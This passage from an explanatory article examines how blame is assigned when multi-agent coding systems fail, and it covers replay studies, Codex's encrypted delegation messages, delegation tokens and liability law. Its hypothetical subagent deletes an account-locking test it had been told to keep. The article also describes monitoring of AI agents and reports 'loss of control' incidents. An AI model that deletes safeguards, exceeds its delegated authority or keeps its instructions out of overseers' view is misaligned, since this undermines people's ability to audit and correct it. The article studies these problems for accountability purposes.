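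Choosing a category often requires reading the text of the messages. If `/root` told the cleanup subagent to keep every test, the subagent disobeyed when it deleted tests. If `/root` passed on the developer's vague phrase without asking what it covered, the better label is a failure to ask for clarification.

MAST also assumes that the agents share one process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of MAST's kinds of failure, including lost conversation history, do not arise between agents with separate owners and private contexts. Other failures arise only between such agents, for example when one never discovers that another owner's agent could have done the job.

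### Two errors, each sufficient

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because failures can have several interacting causes. The counterfactual test, which asks whether correcting one step would have prevented the failure, works poorly in some of these cases.

Suppose the web shop keeps its limit of five wrong passwords in a settings file. `/root/login` writes a new login that never reads the limit. Later, `/root/cleanup` deletes the settings file. Either error alone would stop accounts from locking.

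| Error corrected | Do accounts lock? |
|---|---|
| Neither | No |
| Only the login code | No, because the limit is gone |
| Only the deletion | No, because the code never reads the limit |
| Both | Yes |

When either of two errors would cause the failure on its own, correcting only one doesn't prevent it. Neither error then counts as decisive under the test, although together they explain the whole failure. Researchers who study causation call this overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two simultaneous fatal shots.

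Zhang and colleagues' definition may avoid the problem because it allows actions after the corrected step to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If those actions include the deletion, correcting the login code repairs both errors and the run succeeds. But `/root/login` then gets all the blame because it acted first. On this reading, even a harmless early mistake could count as decisive, because correcting it would also correct the harmful ones after it.

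There are at least three alternatives. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of financial agents, looks for the fewest messages that have to be corrected to remove the loss. In the web shop, the same method finds two errors, so the developer knows to fix both.

The second alternative, the Shapley value, divides the blame between the errors. An error's share is the average difference that correcting it makes, taken over every order in which the errors could be corrected. If the developer corrects the login code first, nothing changes until they also restore the settings file, so restoring the file gets all the credit. In the opposite order, correcting the login code gets all the credit. Each error therefore receives half the blame.

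The third is a degree of responsibility devised by Chockler and Halpern, which *AUDITA* (2026) uses for groups of agents. An error's degree is 1 if correcting it alone would have prevented the failure, and 1/2 if one other error had to be corrected as well. These degrees are not shares and need not add up to 1. The difference shows in the original story, where the shop got an unsafe login because the code did not lock accounts and the test that would have revealed this was missing:

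| Case | Counterfactual test | Shapley share of each error | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login ignores the limit, settings file deleted | Neither decisive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Login does not lock accounts, test deleted | Both decisive | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley shares are the same in both cases, although the developer could have prevented the second failure with either correction alone. The degree of responsibility differs between the cases. For repairs, the smallest set of corrections that would have prevented the failure is more useful than either number.

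Another difficult case is preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. If `/root/cleanup` deleted a test file just before `/root/tests` would have deleted it, correcting `/root/cleanup` would not have saved the file. Halpern's modified definition of causation allows an investigator to hold other facts as they actually were, including the fact that `/root/tests` deleted nothing. With that fact held fixed, correcting `/root/cleanup` would have saved the file, so the deletion by `/root/cleanup` counts as a cause of the loss.

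*AUDITA* also marks an agent that faithfully relays an instruction as a conduit rather than the instruction's origin. This distinction could be very important for `/root`, but an investigator can draw it only by comparing what `/root` received with what it sent.

### Replaying the run

People and models usually apply the counterfactual test by reading. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, prompts a model to identify the single error without which the run could have succeeded. An investigator can instead test this experimentally by replay, restarting the agents from an intermediate point and seeing how the run ends. Models choose their output partly at random, so one replay proves little. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent repeat a chosen step and measures how the range of outcomes shifts, though its validation used synthetic cases.

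The most thorough test on coding agents comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They define V(hₜ) as the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step t. The loss at that step is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

and the step's share of responsibility is this loss divided by the chance of success at the start. Here is an invented run:

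| Point in the run | Chance of success | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | |
| After step 4 | 40% | 33% |
| After step 9 | 15% | 42% |
| After step 12 | 0% | 25% |

No step accounts for half the loss, so Shen and colleagues would call this a gradual failure. Of 47 real failures by the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, they found that 30 were gradual. In one run they describe, the agent turned to the wrong class in the code at step 6. Of 32 restarts from before that step, 9 succeeded, and none of the 32 restarts from after it did.

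The researchers then asked four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each failed run. Only 7 of 188 answers pointed to the step with the largest loss. The two GPT-6 models also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

The figure of 7 in 188 may understate the models' accuracy. In simulations, the researchers' method found the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time, because several small losses can be nearly equal. The researchers also checked the models more directly by restarting the agent just before and just after each step a model had named. The measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of 95 such steps. Most of these checks used only 16 restarts on each side, too few to detect a small loss reliably, but large losses at the named steps were clearly rare. A human annotator did little better than the models, naming the step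 with the largest loss in 2 of 30 failed runs.

In 81% of the steps with the largest loss, the agent was only reading something, and the harm probably came from how it interpreted what it read. A developer who scans a log for suspicious commands could easily miss such a step.

Replay took an average of 331 restarts per failure and was not always possible. The researchers could reconstruct only about three-quarters of the runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. The agents they studied worked alone, so the results do not show how well anyone can assign blame within a group.

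This method also doesn't solve the problem of two errors that are each enough to cause the failure. In the web shop, the chance of success would fall to almost zero when `/root/login` ignored the limit. Deleting the settings file would then not lower it further, so `/root/cleanup` would receive no blame. If a developer corrected only the login code, accounts would still never lock.

Comparing ordinary repeated runs takes fewer resources. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a tool, FAMAS, that runs the same task several times and scores how suspicious each agent and action is. This method finds patterns associated with failure but doesn't test whether a particular change makes a difference, as replaying a run with that change does.

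Encryption restricts replay but may not rule it out. If OpenAI's servers accepted an old encrypted order in a new session, the web shop's developer could restart the cleanup subagent 20 times from the same order without reading it. Deletions in 19 of those runs would point towards the order or the model's general habits, while deletions in only one would suggest an unlucky run. But the developer could not change one phrase of the order to test whether it mattered.

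### What happens when part of the record is missing

Chen and colleagues came close to measuring how much messages help in tracing a failure by removing information from their complete records. When they hid what each agent had received, including its instructions and messages from other agents, accuracy fell from 66% to 56% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 19% in identifying the step. When they also hid descriptions of the agents and the system, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%.

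This is good evidence that an investigator needs to know what an agent was told, but it does not measure how much Codex's encryption hinders an investigation. The researchers left the agents' outputs visible, so an order from one agent to another could still appear in the sender's output. They also hid standing prompts and other context, some of which a Codex user can still read.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) controlled more precisely which information was missing. It generated simple workflows in which a program updates one record and then checks it. In the faulty runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and later components used that reference correctly. The study gave five recent language models the same runs with different fields hidden.

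With the full record, the models found the origin of the fault between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. With little more than metadata, they still recognised almost every failed run but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. When the researchers hid only the content of the decision (the chosen reference), every model scored zero.

That zero is partly due to the experiment's design. Zhu and Pu built the faulty runs in pairs. The faults in each pair had different origins, but the two runs looked identical once the reference was hidden, so even perfect reasoning could have been right only about half the time. Real logs usually contain other clues, such as the files an agent opened. The experiment shows that missing content can make a diagnosis impossible, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with coding agents.

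The models also often named an origin of the failure when the visible evidence was not enough to identify one. Telling them to answer only when they had enough evidence reduced such answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three models, but the other two still answered every case. A developer who gives a model an encrypted log and asks which agent was at fault may therefore get a confident answer that the log does not support.

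### How to measure the cost of encrypted delegation

Developers have good reasons to expect that hiding the messages between coding agents makes failures harder to diagnose, but how much harder is unknown. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that hides only those messages and measures the effect.

An experiment could use a coding tool with readable orders and an open-weight model that researchers can restart freely. They would collect natural failures and create others by changing one thing at a time. In some runs, the root agent would give a careless order. In others, its order would be careful, but the subagent would disobey it or another subagent would send a misleading note. Some of these runs should end with the same commands and the same code, as in the web shop, because the messages should matter most in those cases. Restarting each run with the suspected error corrected would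 confirm the cause, and correcting errors in pairs would reveal cases with two sufficient causes.

Engineers and language models would then diagnose the failures from one of four versions of the log:

| Version | Messages between agents |
|---|---|
| Full | Readable |
| Encrypted | Ciphertext, with senders, recipients and times visible |
| Second field | Ciphertext and a readable version written by the sending agent |
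| Exact copy | Ciphertext and a copy that a program made from the original |

Everything else in the log would stay the same, and no one would see the same failure twice. The exact copy should produce the same results as the full version, which would be a check on the experiment. The second field would show how much diagnostic value remains when a model writes the readable version, as in Remizov's proposal.

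The researchers should record whether each person or model named the right agent and step, how long they took, and whether they said so when the evidence was insufficient. They should also apply each proposed fix and run the job again, since a developer may repair a fault without naming its exact origin. They should include successful runs to catch people and models that report a mistake in every run.

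The experiment would need roughly 370 independent diagnoses per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 65% to 55% in the share of correctly named agents. The researchers should also report failures caused by orders separately from the rest. Encryption might make it much harder to trace a failure to a careless order but only slightly harder to trace one to a subagent's coding mistake, and an average over both would hide this difference.

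## Who must keep records and who is liable when agents delegate

Even a correct diagnosis of the web shop's missing test would identify only an agent and a step. To decide who is responsible for the deletion, the shop also needs to know who gave that agent power over the files. A useful delegation record states who authorised the work, which powers they passed on, when those powers end, and whether the recipient may pass them to another agent.

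### Tokens for the user, the agent and the task

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose such a record for agents that use outside services on someone's behalf. They build on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a user allow a calendar app to read their airline bookings, and on OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the user is. A company such as Google acts as the OpenID Provider and vouches for identities. The proposal uses three tokens, which are short digital statements that a service can verify:

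- The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the person signs, authorises the agent to act for them. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, and should state when it expires or where a service can check whether the person has withdrawn it. It can also list the limits of the task and an address for logs.

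The developer logs in to the provider, registers the agent and signs the delegation token. The agent then presents its tokens to a service, which checks them before granting access.

South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an agent may perform, such as "remove what we no longer need", from the resources it may use, such as particular folders. They recommend relying mainly on limits to resources, because ordinary software can enforce a list of folders but not a vague instruction. A language model can draft the list from the user's wording, and the user then corrects and approves it. The web shop's developer might have noticed the `tests` folder on such a list. But South and colleagues warn that users can miss subtle errors in the draft, and that they start approving requests without reading them when they receive too many.

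### A chain in which powers can only shrink

An agent may also pass work to another agent. In one example from South and colleagues, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes what the user has authorised. The accounting agent restates those permissions precisely, for example as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves these terms, and the accounting agent can later supply a receipt of what it did.

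A simple rule extends this idea to longer chains. Let P₀ be the set of things the developer may do, P₁ the set that the developer grants to `/root`, and P₂ the set that `/root` grants to `/root/cleanup`. Let T₁ and T₂ be the times at which the two grants expire. The rule is

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀ and T₂ ≤ T₁

An agent can then pass on only powers it has, and only for as long as it has them. With invented settings, the login job might look like this:

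| | Developer | `/root` | `/root/cleanup` |
|---|---|---|---|
| May delete files in | Any folder | `login_old` and `tests` | `login_old` |
| May merge pull requests | Yes | No | No |
| Powers end | When the developer leaves the shop | 18:00 | 15:00 |
| May create further agents | Yes | Yes | No |

The program that runs the agents' commands would stop `/root/cleanup` from deleting the account-locking test, whatever that agent had been ordered to do. If the program checks every link in the chain, the developer can also stop both agents by revoking `/root`'s permissions.

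The rule allows a subagent to have the same powers as the agent that delegates to it. OpenAI's hosted service gives every agent the same tools, so it satisfies the rule without limiting any subagent.

The rule also fails for powers that agents use up. If `/root` may spend €100 on computing and gives each of five subagents a limit of €100, no subagent has a higher limit than `/root`, but together they can spend €500. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that addresses this by reserving the amount against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit before it issues a single-use credential.

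The rule also doesn't stop a subagent from asking a more powerful agent for help. `/root/cleanup` could send `/root` a message asking it to delete the test file. The record would correctly show that `/root` deleted the file and had permission to do so, but the reason would be only in the message.

Authenticated delegation also reduces privacy, because the OpenID Provider can see which services a person's agents use. South and colleagues suggest that agents could instead carry signed credentials that a service can check without contacting a central provider. This would be more private, but OpenID Connect has better-tested tools for tasks such as withdrawing access.

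### NIST's work on agent identity

A record of delegation has to identify the agents, and the United States has no official standard for identifying them. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST mostly asks questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, whether it should depend on particular hardware, software or an organisation, and how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. A permanent identity would make little sense for an agent such as `/root/cleanup`, which may exist for ten minutes, but investigators may need its record for years.

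According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST wants to demonstrate possible answers to the questions in its paper with commercially available technology and publish a practical guide. NIST's paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November, still described the demonstration as planned. Companies can use NIST's questions as a checklist, but the paper places no duties on them.

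### What OpenAI records when it runs Codex

OpenAI (2026) described its precautions in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published on 8 May, four weeks before the company merged the change that encrypts delegation messages. Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but investigators still have to work out why Codex acted and what the user wanted. OpenAI therefore also uses Codex's own logs, which can include users' prompts, approval decisions and the results of tool calls.

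When a security program reports unusual behaviour by Codex, OpenAI uses an AI agent to compare the original request with what Codex did and which actions it had approval for. The security team then reviews the comparison to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real incidents. Staff must log in to Codex through OpenAI's company workspace, so the company's controls apply to their use. Administrators can set limits that users cannot override.

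These measures supply much of a delegation record, but an approval in the log may not come from a person. OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer, itself a subagent, that receives a planned action and its recent context. It can approve low-risk actions and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. A good record would show whether a person or the reviewer approved each action.

OpenAI's later post, *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, lists the measures the company uses for long-running agents: agent identity, observability, sandboxing, automatic review and trusted services that control the agents. Identity probably matters more for these agents than for a one-hour coding task, because the person who started the agent may have changed jobs by the time it causes a problem.

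OpenAI's aim of explaining why an agent acted is hard to reconcile with what encrypted delegation leaves its customers:

| Part of the delegation record | What a Codex customer can read |
|---|---|
| Who requested the work | The user's prompt and account |
| What the subagent could use | Sandbox settings and approval decisions |
| When it worked | When Codex created it and when it ran commands |
| Whether it could create further agents | The limit on levels of subagents |
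| What the root agent told it to do | Ciphertext |

The missing instruction matters most when the subagent was allowed to do what it did, such as deleting a test in a folder it was free to change. OpenAI's list of exported events did not include messages between agents even in May, before the encryption began.

### Which rules applied in November 2026

| Rule or proposal | Status in November 2026 |
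|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Logging duties in the EU AI Act | Adopted, apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Draft concept paper and planned demonstration |
| Authenticated delegation | Research proposal |
| OpenAI's logging of its own agents | Company practice |

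Only the first three are law, and only AB 316 already applied in full. A company can also take on stricter duties by contract. If a bank's contract requires its supplier to keep readable records of every instruction to an agent, the supplier may be unable to use Codex's encrypted delegation, even if no law requires those records.

### Does encrypted delegation breach the EU AI Act?

Vaughan argues that encrypted delegation leaves a gap in the records that Article 12 of the AI Act requires, and says broad enforcement of the Act would begin on 2 August 2026. He is right that a Codex user cannot reconstruct an order without OpenAI's help, but for most users this does not breach the Act.

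The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before they were due to begin. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Vaughan also quotes a requirement of "full reconstructability of algorithmic decisions", which he takes from another website. Those words are not in Article 12. The duties on logs are narrower:

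| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop high-risk systems and put them on the market | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use high-risk systems professionally | Monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |

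Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. Under Article 12, the recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its use. The article lists required log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces.

These duties cover only high-risk systems, and an ordinary coding tool is usually not one. Classification depends mainly on a system's purpose. The Act's list includes systems for hiring and managing workers, grading exams, assessing people's credit and running critical infrastructure safely. It does not include systems for writing software, so the web shop can have agents rewrite its login without taking on duties under Articles 12, 19 or 26.

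The same agents could become part of a high-risk system if a bank used them to assess loan applicants, or if an electricity company used them in a safety system for its grid. If an employer had a model rate its programmers from their Codex logs, the audit trail would itself become input to a high-risk system. When a company repurposes a general tool in this way, Article 25 can make the company the provider, which must ensure that the system can keep proper logs.

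If a bank only uses Codex to write its credit-scoring program, the finished program would be high-risk and would have to log its own operation. The bank would have to describe how it developed the program, including its use of outside tools, but Article 12 does not require a transcript of what the coding agents told each other.

Vaughan's argument is much stronger for an actual high-risk system made up of several agents. Article 13 requires instructions that explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and nobody can interpret ciphertext without the key. However, no article says that a deployer must be able to read every message. A provider could plausibly reply that inputs, commands and results are enough to monitor the system if the messages rarely affected the outcome, but not if one agent could order another to reject a loan applicant. It is also unclear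 who controls an encrypted log when the deployer has the file and OpenAI has the key.

Other parts of the AI Act already require OpenAI, as a maker of general-purpose models, to document its models and to report serious incidents involving the most capable ones. These rules do not give Codex users a right to read messages between their agents.

Vaughan also cites a 2026 report by FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, and advice from the consulting firm McKinsey. FINRA identifies two risks, agents that exceed their authority and reasoning that is hard to trace. McKinsey recommends recording prompts and intermediate reasoning. Both give brokers good reason to be cautious, but as Vaughan reports them, neither prohibits encrypted delegation.

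### When a company is bound by what its agent said

Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a company can be responsible for what a representative does beyond their instructions if an outsider reasonably believed the representative had the authority. This rule is called apparent authority. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how courts will apply such rules to AI agents. They cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its website's chatbot. Air Canada lost because the chatbot was part of its website.

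The web shop could make a similar argument about the identity company's agent, which promised that accounts lock after five wrong passwords. A delegation token would make the dispute easier to settle. If the token authorised the agent to make binding statements about the service, the company could hardly deny the agent's authority. If the token allowed only general advice, the shop would have trouble claiming that it reasonably relied on the promise.

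### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), software developers and AI providers can now be liable in the same way as makers of physical goods. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026) reports that member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while the old one still governs earlier products.

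Suppose the web shop releases an app in 2027 that stores customers' family photos and uses the new login. An attacker guesses a password after hundreds of attempts and deletes a customer's photos. The customer could claim against the shop as the app's manufacturer. They would have to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but not which agent deleted the account-locking test or what order it had received. Reed Smith notes that companies cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, so the shop could not avoid it through its terms of use.

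Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* explains that a court can order disclosure of evidence once a claim is "plausible". If the shop withholds relevant evidence, the court can presume that the app was defective. The directive limits disclosure to necessary and proportionate evidence that the defendant has at its disposal. The shop could hand over the code changes, the commands and the encrypted orders, but could not decrypt the orders. No court has yet decided whether ciphertext would satisfy a disclosure order from a court. The customer would probably not need the orders here, since a test of the app would show that it never locks an account.

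The directive gives the shop much less help. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) describes it as covering damage to natural persons (people, not companies). Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work. It also covers lost or corrupted data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. The shop therefore could not claim for lost sales, a damaged business database or the cost of repairing the login. Even a private customer could not use the directive to claim for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone, though other laws may help.

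To get compensation from OpenAI, the shop has to rely on its contract or on national rules about fault, which the directive leaves in place. `/root`'s order to the subagent could be important evidence, because the shop might want to show that it told `/root` to preserve every test and that `/root` left this instruction out. A customer worried about such a dispute could ask for a contract term requiring OpenAI to decrypt specific orders on request.

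### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. If a plaintiff blames an AI system for harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system cannot use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Baker Botts describes the rule as narrow but targeted. It does not make anyone automatically liable, so a plaintiff still has to prove a claim such as negligence. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that no one could have foreseen it. According to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, they can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault.

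ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". AB 316 concerns harm to the plaintiff, so whether it affects this case depends on whose losses the state's claims cover.

Suppose a Californian customer of the web shop sues both the shop and OpenAI. Neither could defend itself by saying that `/root/cleanup` acted on its own, no matter how many agents stood between the developer's request and the deletion. But OpenAI could blame the shop for letting agents delete files without approval and then merging the change without noticing the missing test. The shop could reply that OpenAI's model had turned a reasonable request into a careless order.

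Encryption puts the shop at a disadvantage in this dispute. The shop's prompt, approval settings and code review are readable, and they mostly show what the shop did. The order, which might show the model was at fault, is encrypted. The shop could ask the court to make OpenAI decrypt it, provided the ciphertext and the key both still existed.
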